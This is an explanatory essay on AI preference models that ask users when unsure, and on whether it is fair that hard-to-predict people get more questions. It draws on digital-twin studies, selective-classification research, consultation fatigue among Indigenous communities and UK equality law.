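# Unequal consultation when an AI system asks the people it cannot predict

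## How a system comes to ask some people more often than others

A preference model predicts what a particular person would choose or approve. An organisation can use a system that acts on these predictions to decide on behalf of people who lack the time to make every decision themselves. When a prediction is too uncertain, the system can ask the person, which is called deferral by asking. Models predict some people better than others, so the system asks some people more often. People disagree, or could reasonably disagree, about whether this inequality wrongs anyone, and whom. Few studies address this question directly, and most of the useful evidence comes from similar cases, such as surveys that return to the same respondents and assemblies that invite citizens by lot.

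### What a preference model predicts

The model uses whatever record a person has left, such as past choices, messages and statements about what she values, to estimate the probability that she holds a given view. For example, it might estimate a 93% chance that a resident approves of a proposal to close a street to cars on Sundays.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made this kind of prediction easier to attempt because they can work from a person's own words and don't need a tidy record of her votes. *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025) introduced a public benchmark, or standard test, for fitting a language model to one user's "subtle and idiosyncratic" preferences. A digital twin is a language model that has data about one real person and answers as that person would.

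*Guardian Angels*, a 2026 proposal, would give each person a model that emulates her values and preferences and so extends what she can do. Its method includes active learning, in which the system picks the questions whose answers would improve the model most. Because answers train the model as well as settle the case at hand, the system tends to ask more questions of people it has little information about.

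### Buterin's voting agent

Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the blockchain network Ethereum, proposed a system with deferral by asking in a post on X on 21 February 2026. He proposed it for decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), whose members vote online, usually with digital tokens, on spending and rules. In *Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin proposes AI 'stewards' to help reinvent DAO governance*, Rodrigues (2026) reports his view that a DAO faces "many thousands of decisions" and that most people have neither the time nor the skill to make them. Members who cannot keep up tend to hand their votes to large token holders and then have little further say.

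Under Buterin's proposal, each member would run a personal language model that learns from her writing and stated values and votes for her. The model would give her the relevant context and ask how to vote only if the issue is important and it is unsure what she would choose. Otherwise it would vote on its best guess, even on an important issue if it is confident of her choice.

Each agent serves one owner and applies the rule to her alone, without comparing her to other owners. One owner might hear from her agent twice a year and another twice a week, and both agents would be working as designed. Buterin offered a design, so it is not yet known how often real agents would ask, or whom.

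### From prediction to question

The system decides whether to ask by weighing the chance and harm of a wrong decision against the trouble a question would cause. It first gives each option a probability and picks the most likely one. It then estimates the chance that this pick is wrong. If the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the predictions it makes at 80% confidence turn out right, the chance of error is one minus the confidence.

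In symbols, let p be the model's confidence in its best guess, L the loss from acting on a wrong guess, and c the cost of asking. Acting costs (1 − p)L on average. Asking costs c, provided that the person's own answer is right. The system should therefore ask when

(1 − p)L > c, or equivalently 1 − p > c/L.

If a wrong vote is ten times as bad as an interruption, the system asks whenever its doubt exceeds 10%, and if it is fifty times as bad, the threshold falls to 2%. Buterin's two conditions are a rough version of this rule, with doubt standing for 1 − p and importance for L.

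A threshold can turn a small difference in how well the model predicts people into a large difference in how often the system asks them. Suppose the system asks whenever the model's confidence is below 90%, and fifty similar decisions come up in a year. A resident whom the model predicts with 91% confidence each time gets no questions, while her neighbour, at 89%, gets fifty. In practice confidence varies from one decision to the next, which softens the effect, but there is no reason to expect a person's question load (the number of questions they receive in a given period) to be proportional to how badly the model predicts them.

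The system can even ask hard-to-predict people less often than others. A person is hard to predict if the model is wrong about her choices, or unsure of them, more often than it is for other people. The system asks when the model is unsure, and that uncertainty may be a poor guide to its errors. When the model is confident but wrong, the system repeatedly makes bad decisions for her without asking. The stakes are also partly a guess, and a model that misjudges what she would choose may well misjudge how much she would mind. It could then treat a decision as trivial when she would have wanted a say.

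Machine learning researchers developed this arithmetic for a different setting, in which a classifier (a model that sorts cases into categories) hands some cases to a human expert. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) traces the development from early systems, which passed a case on when their confidence was low. Work from 2016 built the option of declining into training, with a fixed penalty for each case declined. In *Predict Responsibly* (2017), Madras and colleagues introduced learning to defer, in which the system also accounts for how well the human will decide the case. In their example, a model detects melanoma and passes some cases to a doctor. If the doctor is worse than the model at recognising one type of melanoma, the model should keep those cases even when its confidence is low. Using a fixed penalty is equivalent to assuming that the human is equally accurate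 on every case.

When the question is what a person wants, the person affected is also the expert. Her answer mostly determines the right answer, so a fixed penalty for asking is a fair approximation as long as she answers with care. If she clicks through her fortieth question without reading it, the approximation fails and the system needs something closer to what Madras and colleagues proposed.

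Merging the two roles also changes what fairness requires. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) lets a designer add a fairness constraint that the combined system of model and human must have the same error rate in every demographic group. In a hospital, the doctor does the extra work of preventing errors that would harm patients, but when a system predicts preferences, the people who would suffer the errors do that work themselves. If the model is worse at predicting one group, a designer who wants equal error rates has to ask that group more questions or let errors rise in the other group. I suspect most designers would ask more questions.

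Learning to defer can also entrench differences in how often the system asks each person. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* explains that the classifier may specialise in the cases it decides itself and disregard those it defers. Training a preference model this way would do little to improve its predictions about the people it already asks. A model that learns from every answer avoids this, so the problem depends on the training method.

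### One person's choice, or the whole group's

A system may ask a person a question to get her choice right. Her vote, care plan or share of a budget depends on the answer, so nobody else can answer for her. It may also ask to estimate what a whole group wants, and then it matters much less who answers, as long as those who do are representative of the group.

Every error misrepresents an individual, but errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the group total. If a model wrongly records 50 residents as supporters and another 50 as opponents, it misrepresents 100 people but still gets the town's total right. If all 100 errors lean the same way, as they might when the model misreads one neighbourhood, the total is wrong too. The direction of the errors therefore matters more to the group estimate than their number.

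Buterin's agent asks its owner questions so that it can cast her vote correctly, and her vote counts whether she supplied it or the agent predicted it. For the group, he describes separate tools for public conversation, which gather information and find common ground among many participants before anyone responds. An organisation confuses these purposes if it collects answers to settle individual votes and then treats them as a survey of opinion, because the people it asked are those the model could not predict confidently, and they may not be representative of everyone else.

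### Doubt that answers remove and doubt that stays

A model's prediction about a person may be uncertain because the model has too little data about her. Machine learning researchers call this epistemic uncertainty, and more data reduces it. The prediction may also be uncertain because the person has no settled answer. She may be undecided, or she might say yes on Monday and no on Thursday. This is usually called aleatoric uncertainty, and collecting more answers does not remove it.

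Suppose that a resident approves of street closures with a fixed probability q, and that the model estimates q from n of her past answers. The standard error of that estimate, roughly its typical distance from the truth, is √(q(1 − q)/n). For a resident with q = 0.95, it falls from about 11 percentage points after 4 answers to about 2 points after 100. The model can then vote on her behalf and be right 95% of the time. For a resident with q = 0.5, a hundred answers also reduce the standard error to about 5 points, but the model's next guess will still be wrong half the time because she is equally likely to approve or disapprove.

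Only when the uncertainty is epistemic does the system ask fewer questions as answers accumulate, and even then new subjects bring new uncertainty. A single confidence figure does not distinguish the kinds of uncertainty, because 60% may mean that the data are thin or that the person is undecided. The system can ask her the same question twice, some weeks apart, and check whether the answers agree, though this adds to the number of questions she has to answer. It can also fit several models to different parts of her data. If the models disagree, the data are probably too thin.

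Some people look undecided but have consistent reasons that the system can't see. A resident might vote on bus routes according to where her mother is living that year, which the system never records. Her votes would stay hard to predict even as her yes and no answers accumulated, though one question about her reasons might resolve the uncertainty. The formal set-up in *Who Should Predict?* allows for this, since the human may have information that the classifier lacks. It would be wrong to attribute the frequent questions this resident gets to her own indecision.

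### A town of 1,000 residents

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 residents, an AI system uses a preference model to vote on each resident's behalf in 100 equally important decisions a year. The system consults a resident when the model's prediction for her is uncertain. Predictions are uncertain for about 5% of decisions for the 900 residents in group A, and about 40% for the 100 residents in group B.

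| | Group A | Group B | Whole town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Questions per resident per year | 5 | 40 | 8.5 on average |
| Questions in total | 4,500 | 4,000 | 8,500 |
| Share of all questions | 53% | 47% | 100% |

Group B, a tenth of the town, receives nearly half the questions. If the doubtful cases are spread evenly over the year, a person's chance of being asked about a given decision (the selection probability) is 5% in group A and 40% in group B. On a typical decision, 45 residents of group A and 40 of group B then answer. The effect on the outcome depends on how the town counts the answers.

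A limit on the total number of questions would not help group B much. *Who Should Predict?* allows for a cap on the percentage of cases that go to the human, because human time is limited. The town asks residents about 8.5% of its 100,000 individual votes, so it would meet a 10% cap without changing anything. Such a cap makes sense for one doctor, but it doesn't control how the work is divided among a thousand people.

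If the council wanted only to estimate the town's overall opinion, it could use the same 8,500 questions to ask 85 randomly chosen residents about each decision. Each resident would get an average of 8.5 questions a year, and the estimate would be within about 10 percentage points of the truth 95% of the time, without a preference model. But the 915 residents not asked about a decision would have no individual vote on it.

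The shares may not even out over time. Suppose that all of group A's doubts come from thin data and halve each year. Half of group B's doubts do the same, but the other half come from people who have not made up their minds, and these do not shrink. Group A's load then falls from 5 questions to 2.5 in the second year and 1.25 in the third. Group B's falls from 40 to 30 to 25, and never drops below 20. Both groups get fewer questions, but group B's share of the questions rises from 47% to 69%. If all of group B's doubts also came from thin data and halved each year, its load would fall to 10 by the third year and its share would stay at 47%.

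The extra questions could be seen as an unfair burden on group B, because its members have to work to make up for a weakness in the model. They could also be seen as something group B is owed, because without them the system would more often decide against what the group's members want. A third view is that they give group B too much influence, because a tenth of the residents supply almost half of the answers the town receives.

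## Which people the models predict poorly

The 40% figure for group B was an assumption. To find out who would belong to such a group in practice, researchers ask people and a language model standing in for them the same questions, then compare the answers. They rarely check whether the model's confidence was low when the answers differed, although a system that asks people when its confidence is low depends on this.

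### Digital twins against their own humans

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,784 people in the United States with their digital twins in 19 studies. The researchers, mostly at Columbia University, preregistered the studies, recording their plans before collecting the data. The participants had already answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The researchers gave each person's answers to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and asked it to answer new questions as that person would. The new questions covered 164 outcomes, from willingness to share a news story to willingness to pay more tax for health care. *Science Advances* has published the study, according to Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*.

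Accuracy here is one minus the average distance between the person's answer and the twin's, as a share of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, their answers are one point apart out of a possible six, so the accuracy is 0.833. Random answers scored 0.629, so the scores should be compared with that number rather than with zero.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
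|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The difference between 0.748 and 0.746 was not statistically significant. Adding over 500 questions to facts such as age, income and party did almost nothing to improve guesses of a person's actual answer.

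The extra answers improved the correlation, which measures how well the twins capture differences between people. Suppose one person rates a feeling at 2 and another at 4. Twins with only demographic facts might both answer 3, while twins with the full record might answer 3 and 5. Each twin is still one point off, but the second pair puts the two people in the right order. Getting the order right is of limited use to a voting agent, which must predict whether its owner would approve of a proposal. Peng and colleagues conclude that twins are barely better at this than a model with no personal data. Correlations were also lower on political questions than on others.

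Newer models have not been much better at predicting people. Peng and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and neither did significantly better than GPT-4.1. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) tested six models on 17 earlier tasks with people from the same panel. Accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, and two older DeepSeek models were slightly more accurate than the newer DeepSeek V4-Flash. On about half of the tasks, the correlation between twins and people was no higher than random answers could produce.

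### Which groups the twins matched best

Peng and colleagues also looked at whose twins were most accurate. They calculated the average accuracy of each participant's twin across the outcomes and turned the 14 demographic questions into 61 yes-or-no variables. They then trained XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, to predict accuracy from those variables. They used the trained model to estimate what the twins' average accuracy would be if, for example, everyone had a postgraduate degree and nothing else about them changed. They did the same for each level of education, income and the other characteristics.

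The twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for people with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. The analysis was exploratory, and the article's main text plots these gaps but gives no numbers for them. The results are better evidence of which groups the twins matched less well than of how large the gaps are.

Part of the advantage for moderates could come from how the predictions are scored. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that always answered 4 would score 1.0 for a person who answers 4 and 0.5 for a person who answers 7, without any information about either person. Whatever the cause, the twin still gives the wrong answer for the person with the strong view.

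Older evidence from Brazil shows the same pattern for education but not for moderates. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, describes an experiment that he and two colleagues first published in 2024. During the 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals. The 67 proposals came from the programmes of the two main candidates, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The researchers trained six language models on half of the volunteers and used them to predict the other half's choices from demographic profiles. LLaMA-2, the most accurate, got 77% right. These models are several generations old, so the percentages are of historical interest.

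All six models predicted liberals better than conservatives or centrists, and college-educated people better than others. The sample contained more liberals than conservatives, but the researchers retrained the models on equal numbers from each group before comparing them, so that imbalance does not explain the gap. The text that companies first trained the models on may still have favoured some groups.

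Gudiño-Rosero also cites a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues, which found that language models most accurately reproduced the preferences of young, low-income moderates who had not finished high school. Peng and colleagues found the reverse for income and education. The studies used different models and questions. Their different tasks may also explain some of the disagreement, since a model can match a group's overall opinion and still predict its individual members poorly. A town council could not take a list of hard-to-predict groups from this literature and would have to measure its own model's errors on its own residents.

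### Why some people are harder to predict

Sparse data is the obvious cause of poor predictions. The Brazilian volunteers each judged about 33 of the 2,211 possible pairs of proposals, or 1.5%. Gudiño-Rosero also notes that the text and video needed to build a good digital twin are more available for some people than for others.

A long record can contain little that is relevant to the question being asked. A resident might have sent thousands of messages without mentioning bus routes. Peng and colleagues trained XGBoost on the full personal records and up to 650 other participants' answers to the question it had to predict, but the correlation between its predictions and people's answers stayed below 0.29. Most of what made people answer differently was apparently missing from the 500 questions. When Zhang and Ma predicted answers to personality questions, using only the items most closely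 related to personality worked nearly as well as using the entire record.

Some people also hold views that cut across party lines. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, had models answer questions from three American surveys using demographic profiles that included party and ideology. Party explained between 2.5 and 7.6 times as much of the variation in the models' answers as it did in people's. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which the researchers queried in October 2026, produced the highest figure, and its answers for members of the same party varied less than half as much as those of real members. They tested it on only one survey, at a low reasoning setting, and it answered all of a person's questions in one go, which may have made the answers more uniform. Unlike a digital twin, it also had no personal record to work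 from.

Views like these are not rare. According to research going back to the 1960s, which Bang and colleagues draw on, most citizens form opinions issue by issue, and consistent ideology is found mainly among people who follow politics closely. In the Brazilian experiment, the models usually predicted choices better than a simple rule that matched liberals with Lula's proposals and conservatives with Bolsonaro's. The rule did better in three of 24 comparisons, all of which involved liberals choosing a policy from Bolsonaro's programme.

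People who don't follow the party line can still have settled opinions. Bang and colleagues found that people with weaker party loyalties gave answers that were just as stable when they were surveyed again. A model can learn these people's opinions, but each answer is less useful for predicting the others. If a resident follows her party on everything, the model can predict her view on policing from her view on taxes, but if she decides issue by issue, it may need to ask about both. A resident who decides this way could therefore keep getting many questions for years, even though she always knows what she thinks.

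Bang and colleagues propose giving each simulated person stable, randomly drawn departures from the party line. This makes a simulated public more realistic, but it cannot identify which real residents depart from their party's line, or on which issues.

Many recommender systems suggest films or products by finding users with similar past ratings and recommending what those users liked. They have a related problem with users whose tastes do not consistently agree with any group, whom researchers call "grey sheep". Such a user may have rated hundreds of films, but the system has no close match for her, so its suggestions tend towards whatever is generally popular. Collecting more data from an under-represented group helps the system predict other members of that group, but it helps much less with a grey sheep because hardly anyone resembles her.

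Language models can also predict poorly when facts about a person suggest different answers. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) gives the example of someone whose sex suggests one answer and whose education suggests another. The models produced arguments for both answers but failed to weigh them and reach the person's likely answer. On half of the survey questions tested, the models took the same side whatever demographic profile they received.

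Finally, people sometimes answer the same question differently when asked again. Peng and colleagues cite an earlier test in which twins were 72% accurate, or 88% as accurate as people's own repeated answers. This means people matched their own earlier answers about 82% of the time, and no twin could be expected to do much better.

### Confident guesses about unusual people

The system never consults a person about the choices that its model gets confidently wrong. Such errors could be common for unusual people, because digital twins tend to vary less than the people they represent. Peng and colleagues found this on 154 of the 164 outcomes they studied. On a seven-point scale, the average twin's answer was also about 1 point from that of a generic model with no personal data, but 1.5 points from that of its human. Zhang and Ma's results fit this pattern, since their models' errors shifted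 steadily with the person's own answer, as they would if the predictions stayed too close to the middle.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins*, had 500 twins complete a questionnaire about distrust of the health system and compared the results with those of 400 jurors in Philadelphia. On a five-point item about whether medical records are kept private, the jurors' answers had a standard deviation of 1.18 and the twins' only 0.32, so nearly all the twins gave the same answer. The twins were also more trusting on average. Part of the difference may be real, because the jurors were not the people the twins were modeled on and had answered some twenty years earlier. Still, if a patient badly distrusts how a hospital handles her records, her twin probably wouldn't share that distrust.

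A model's guesses can have a narrow spread without the model being overconfident, because someone who knows little about a person should guess close to the average. If the correlation between the available information and people's answers is 0.2, the guesses with the smallest squared error vary only a fifth as much as the answers do. Such guesses do no harm if the model gives them suitably low confidence, because the system will then ask the person. Peng and colleagues recorded the twins' answers but not their confidence, so their study cannot show how often a twin gave a wrong answer with high confidence.

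Bang and colleagues did look at the probabilities behind the answers. For Qwen, an open model, the probabilities were spread so widely that two draws for the same simulated person agreed less often than a real person's two answers. A system that relied on them would ask everybody a great many questions. The researchers then "sharpened" the probabilities, raising the high ones and lowering the low ones until the simulated people answered as consistently as real ones. With ordinary demographic profiles, this pushed the simulated members of each party towards the same typical answers. An engineer might make the same adjustment to cut down on needless questions, but the model would then be confidently wrong about residents who depart from their party.

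### Whether confidence tracks error in smaller groups

The best evidence on this comes from classifiers for images and text. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studied models that make a prediction only when their confidence passes a threshold and otherwise abstain. The town's rule is the same, except that the system asks the person instead of abstaining. The study used five datasets in which a misleading shortcut works for most cases. For example, a model can learn to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays by spotting the tube that doctors use to drain it. The model then misses the fluid in patients without a tube, who still need treatment.

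Raising the threshold improved average accuracy on all five datasets, but the group with the lowest accuracy improved less or got worse. In a dataset of celebrity photos, accuracy for that group fell as the threshold rose, because the model's most confident predictions for the group were the most likely to be wrong. In a dataset of sentence pairs, when the model abstained on half of all cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next-worst group. Jones and colleagues found that the worst groups had "disproportionately many confident but incorrect examples".

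A preference model could use political party as a shortcut of this kind. Party gives the right answer for most people, and the residents for whom it fails look just like the others in the data. This is an inference from other kinds of prediction, and Jones and colleagues chose datasets where they knew models took shortcuts. Their results show that a model's confidence can fail in this way, but not how often it would in a town.

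Asking people also does less harm than abstaining. Jones and colleagues measured accuracy only on the cases that the model decided itself, but in the town the residents decide the rest. As long as they answer correctly, a higher threshold can never increase the number of wrong decisions in any group. It can still widen the relative gap between groups. In the sentence-pair figures, when the model never abstained, it was wrong about 35 of every 100 cases in the worst group and 23 in the next. If it decided half of the cases in each group and people answered the others correctly, the errors would fall to 12.5 and 2.5. The worst group would then have five times as many errors as the other, up from one and a half times.

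In other settings, the model is more uncertain about the people it predicts badly. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) cites several studies in which uncertainty was concentrated in under-represented groups, so a system that abstained when unsure would abstain on them more often. The same group can receive extra questions where the model is unsure and suffer extra errors where it is wrongly confident. The number of questions a group receives is therefore a poor measure of how well the system represents that group.

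A model can be well calibrated for the town as a whole but badly calibrated for a minority. Suppose it predicts the votes of 1,000 residents with 90% confidence each, and the system asks a resident only when confidence is below 90%. For 100 of the residents, the traits that usually predict a vote predict the wrong one.

| | Typical residents | Unusual residents | Whole town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
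| Model's confidence | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Correct predictions | 855 (95%) | 45 (45%) | 900 (90%) |
| Wrong votes | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| Questions asked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model would pass the town's calibration check because 90% of its predictions are correct. But more than half of the wrongly predicted votes belong to a tenth of the residents, and the system asks none of them. Calibration across groups is a stricter standard that requires the model's confidence to match its accuracy within each group. The model's confidence for the unusual residents would then have to be 45%, and the system would ask them all.

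Meeting that standard requires data that the system does not normally collect. It receives answers only when the model is unsure, so it has no record of the model's confident mistakes. Jones and colleagues reduced the disparities by training models to be about equally accurate across groups, but they needed to know during training which group each case belonged to, and no one records which people are grey sheep.

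A council could find some of these residents by asking everyone a few questions whose answers the model was already confident it could predict. Suppose each resident gets five such questions a year, the accuracy rates in the table hold for every question, and errors are independent. If the council looked more closely at anyone whose answers the model got wrong at least twice, it would pick out about 87 of the 100 unusual residents and about 20 of the 900 others. Real residents would be harder to sort, because someone can have unusual views on bus routes and typical views on everything else, and the five questions might not include one about buses.

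## The view that repeated asking is an unfair burden

Once a council had found its unusual residents this way, it would probably send them more questions. Someone who sees repeated asking as an unfair burden would object that these residents are doing extra work because the council's model is poor, even though they didn't build the model or choose its data.

### What a question costs

Time is the easiest part of the burden to measure. Suppose a resident of the town of 1,000 needs ten minutes to read about a decision and answer. A member of group A then spends 50 minutes a year on her 5 questions, and a member of group B spends 6 hours and 40 minutes on her 40. That might be tolerable for one system, but a person whom one model predicts badly could also get frequent questions from agents for her medical care, her pension and her housing association.

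The questions also take more thought than an ordinary ballot. The agent has already dealt with the decisions it found easy. She won't have made up her mind about some of the rest, so she has to work out what she wants before she can answer.

The resident whose votes on bus routes depend on where her mother is living may sometimes have to give her reasons as well as a yes or no. Residents with more common views rarely have to explain themselves. If the system asks her the same question a few weeks later to check whether she is undecided, she could also think that nobody believed her the first time.

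She has to disclose private facts to explain herself, and the council now knows something about her family that she never meant to tell it. People who guard their privacy are harder to predict because they leave few records, so the system asks them for the information they were withholding. They can refuse, but then the system still predicts them poorly.

The rule for when to ask combines all these burdens into a single value, c, and weighs it against the loss from a wrong vote. Suppose a wrong vote is as bad for a resident as losing 100 minutes, and a question is as bad as losing 10. The system should ask her when the chance that its guess is wrong exceeds 10%. If she is tired of questions by the fortieth and finds it twice as burdensome as the first, the threshold should rise to 20%. A system that keeps c fixed will still ask her when the chance is 15%, although guessing would lose her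 the equivalent of 15 minutes on average and the question loses her 20. This mistake harms only people who get many questions.

### Who is responsible for the missing data

On this view, the builder causes the unequal questioning, because it decides whose records to collect and whose answers to train on. If it recruited mostly graduates, people without degrees get more questions because of a choice they had no part in. The builder then uses their answers to correct the model without paying for them.

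This argument covers only part of the burden. *Unequal Uncertainty* quotes earlier work by the legal scholar Holli Sargeant and a co-author, who hold the modeller legally responsible for uncertainty that comes from "estimation and modelling". They treat aleatoric uncertainty, the kind that more data cannot remove, as a general risk. In the town, under the earlier assumptions, thin data account for 20 of group B's 40 questions a year and all 5 of group A's. They therefore explain 15 of group B's 35 extra questions, and undecided residents explain the other 20.

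Even a lack of data about someone may not be anyone's fault. A builder could collect as much about each person as Peng and colleagues did and still not learn where a resident's mother lives, and arguably it shouldn't try to find out.

But an organisation can owe people the cost of being consulted without being at fault. In 2017 an Ontario court considered a limestone quarry planned in the territory of the Saugeen Ojibway Nation. According to a summary on Mondaq, a legal news site, the court observed that consultation was needed because a company wanted the quarry, usually for gain, and the government wanted it to go ahead. The government therefore "should not reasonably expect" the Nation to pay for consultation from its general resources. On this reasoning, whoever wants a project should pay for the consultation it requires. Similar reasoning applies to a council that adopts voting agents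 to avoid the trouble of holding votes.

The comparison is weaker when the questions serve the person who answers them. The Nation had no stake in the quarry, whereas a resident's answer helps the agent cast her own vote correctly. If she would otherwise vote on all 100 decisions herself, an agent that asks her about 40 saves her 60. She could still complain that her neighbour is spared 95, but a smaller benefit is harder to call a burden. Few people vote on everything, though, and for a DAO member who used to vote twice a year, 40 questions are mostly new work. The comparison is also stronger when the system picks questions to improve its model, as *Guardian Angels* proposes, because the builder may gain more from the answers than the person who gives them.

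Speakers whom voice recognition mishears have long had to make up for gaps in developers' training data. In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues published a test of five commercial systems on recorded interviews. The systems made about 35 errors per 100 words for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers, and the researchers recommended training on more varied speech. Those error rates are no guide to current systems, but they illustrate how lower accuracy creates more work for the speaker. If each word failed independently at those rates, a system would recognize a four-word command correctly 43% of the time for a white speaker and 18% of the time for a Black speaker. The white speaker would need 2.3 attempts on average and the Black speaker 5.6. In practice, a system that mishears a word once is likely to mishear it again, so repeating it may not help.

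### Cultural taxation, epistemic exploitation and over-research

People in other settings have described being asked too often, and their accounts help separate a tiresome load from an unfair one. In 1994 the psychologist Amado Padilla coined the term "cultural taxation" for a burden on ethnic minority academics, whose universities expect them to represent their group on committees and to supply knowledge of it. RIT, an American university, repeats a description of this burden as a "stealth workload escalator". According to a guide from American River College, the service may bring the institution praise, but the institution doesn't usually reward it.

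Each invitation to a committee may be reasonable, and the person who sends it may not know about the others. The unfairness becomes visible only when someone adds up the invitations and compares them with the work the university rewards, such as research. The questions put to a resident could accumulate unnoticed in the same way. But the academics Padilla describes are invited because they belong to a group, while a preference model may have no information about which group a resident belongs to.

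In *Epistemic Exploitation* (2016), the philosopher Nora Berenstain describes a harsher case, in which privileged people compel marginalised people to educate them about their oppression. She calls this work unpaid, emotionally taxing and coerced, and says it takes time away from other things. The listener's default scepticism adds to the work, because the speaker then has to prove what she has just explained. The speaker is also in a double bind, because refusing to teach has bad consequences for her too.

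Most questions from a voting agent would be nothing like this. Asking whether a resident approves of closing a street doesn't require her to relive anything. The description fits better when a system that assists a hospital or a housing office repeatedly asks a disabled person why she needs what she needs. Cardiff University's *Epistemic Exploitation and Ontic Burnout* quotes a 2015 complaint about Black women having "to explain, show and prove" what is wrong, with no guarantee that the listener will change. A preference model can do better than that listener if it learns from the answers, but if it asks the same person to explain the same need every year, it repeats the behaviour that Berenstain criticises.

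The sociologist Tom Clark found a similar complaint about wasted effort when he looked at claims of over-research in 2008. Some of the qualitative researchers whose accounts he used had met people who were tired of taking part in studies. The researchers attributed this to practical demands such as time, to growing indifference, and to the lack of any visible change after earlier studies. The evidence is indirect because it came from researchers, but it suggests that people's patience depends on what happens to their answers as well as on how many they give.

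### Indigenous communities and consultation fatigue

The burden of frequent requests for input is best documented among Indigenous communities in Canada and the United States, where there are counts of both the requests and the staff who handle them. Canadian governments have a constitutional duty to consult Indigenous peoples before making decisions that could affect their rights. The Hill Times' *Indigenous reps flag ‘significant challenges’ to giving input* (2026) quotes an estimate that this duty arises "hundreds of thousands of times per year".

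Indigenous Corporate Training, a Canadian company, estimates that the province of British Columbia sends about 200,000 referrals a year to some 200 First Nations. That is about 1,000 each, or four every working day. A referral can be anything from a routine permit to cut trees to a proposal for a new mine.

In the United States, Tribal Historic Preservation Offices review federal projects for their effects on historic places. In 2021 they reviewed 125,521 projects on ancestral lands and another 9,854 on tribal lands, according to the National Park Service's *THPOs Statistics* (2022). NCSHPO (2024), an association of preservation officials, reports that there were 221 of these offices in 2024 and that they received an average of $104,000 each in federal money. Even if all 221 had existed in 2021, they would have averaged more than 600 reviews each. At 2024 funding levels, that is roughly $170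 per review, and the money also has to cover other work.

Many of the teams are tiny. In The Tyee (2017), a staff member said a First Nation might, if lucky, have one person to review every environmental assessment, water licence, land-use permit and conservation plan. Justin Roy, a councillor of the Kebaowek First Nation, told Canada's Standing Senate Committee on Indigenous Peoples (*Evidence*, 2026) that his community has a team of five and no core federal funding for consultation. He knew of richer communities with teams of 30 or 40. Osman (2025) reports in *First Nations are getting flooded with requests to consult on projects* that a tribal council in Ontario was receiving a thousand emails a day about mining claims in 2023. An adviser there said "consultation fatigue is a real thing with our communities".

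Government officials accept part of the complaint. Alison McDermott of the federal environment department told the Standing Senate Committee on Indigenous Peoples in May 2026 that poor coordination between departments can lead to consultation fatigue. Communities had also asked for clearer feedback on how their answers affected decisions.

These communities still want to be consulted. Billy-Joe Tuccaro, chief of the Mikisew Cree First Nation, wants mandatory federal consultation on every project that affects First Nations. He told the senators that consultation "is not the issue here" and that the problem is governments hearing his people's concerns and then going ahead anyway. Roy asked for earlier consultation and proper resources. Their testimony is good evidence that a heavy consultation load is unfair when it is unfunded, badly coordinated and has no effect, but not that frequent consultation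 is unfair in itself.

Governments consult these communities because a project may affect their rights, and a better prediction of what they would say wouldn't remove the duty to consult. A voting agent, by contrast, asks because it cannot predict its owner's answer. It also avoids the worst of Tuccaro's complaint, because it votes the way its owner answers. She loses that assurance if the council only uses her answers to estimate the town's opinion.

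### Uncertainty thresholds and UK discrimination law

If a builder's threshold sends far more questions to one group, that group may have a legal remedy. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant and colleagues argue that a neutral threshold can lead to unlawful discrimination in the UK. They consider a model that helps a loan officer or a content moderator but withholds its prediction when its confidence is too low, so that person decides alone. Loan applicants from groups with incomplete credit histories could have their cases decided this way more often, wait longer, and depend more on one officer's judgement.

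The Equality Act 2010 prohibits direct discrimination, which means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex or disability. The Act allows almost no defence, but the claimant would have to show that the AI system's low confidence is a close proxy for the characteristic. UK courts have traditionally required the two to correspond exactly.

Sargeant and colleagues think indirect discrimination would be easier to establish. It occurs when a neutral rule puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage and the organisation cannot justify the rule as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. They expect withholding predictions to fail the proportionality test, because a lender could instead show its officers the prediction with a warning that confidence is low, which might achieve the same aim with less harm to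 the group.

Much of this carries over to questions put to the person affected. "Ask when confidence is below 90%" is also a neutral rule, and a council could find from its own logs that disabled residents get several times as many questions as others. Courts have recognised delay and extra scrutiny as disadvantages, so they might also recognise hours spent answering questions. For direct discrimination, the law compares the claimant with someone who lacks the protected characteristic, so showing that the agent saves her some work would not be a defence if it saves a comparable resident much more.

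The main difference is that when the model is unsure, an official who may be prejudiced decides for a loan applicant, while a resident who is asked decides for herself. Sargeant and colleagues accept that human review sometimes helps a disadvantaged group, for example when a moderator understands a post that the model misread, and that whether it helps depends on the facts of each case. A council could make a stronger case for asking residents, because a resident knows her own wishes better than any official does. Showing her the uncertain prediction would save her some effort, but people tend to give too much weight to a model's first suggestion, so the model's error could become her vote.

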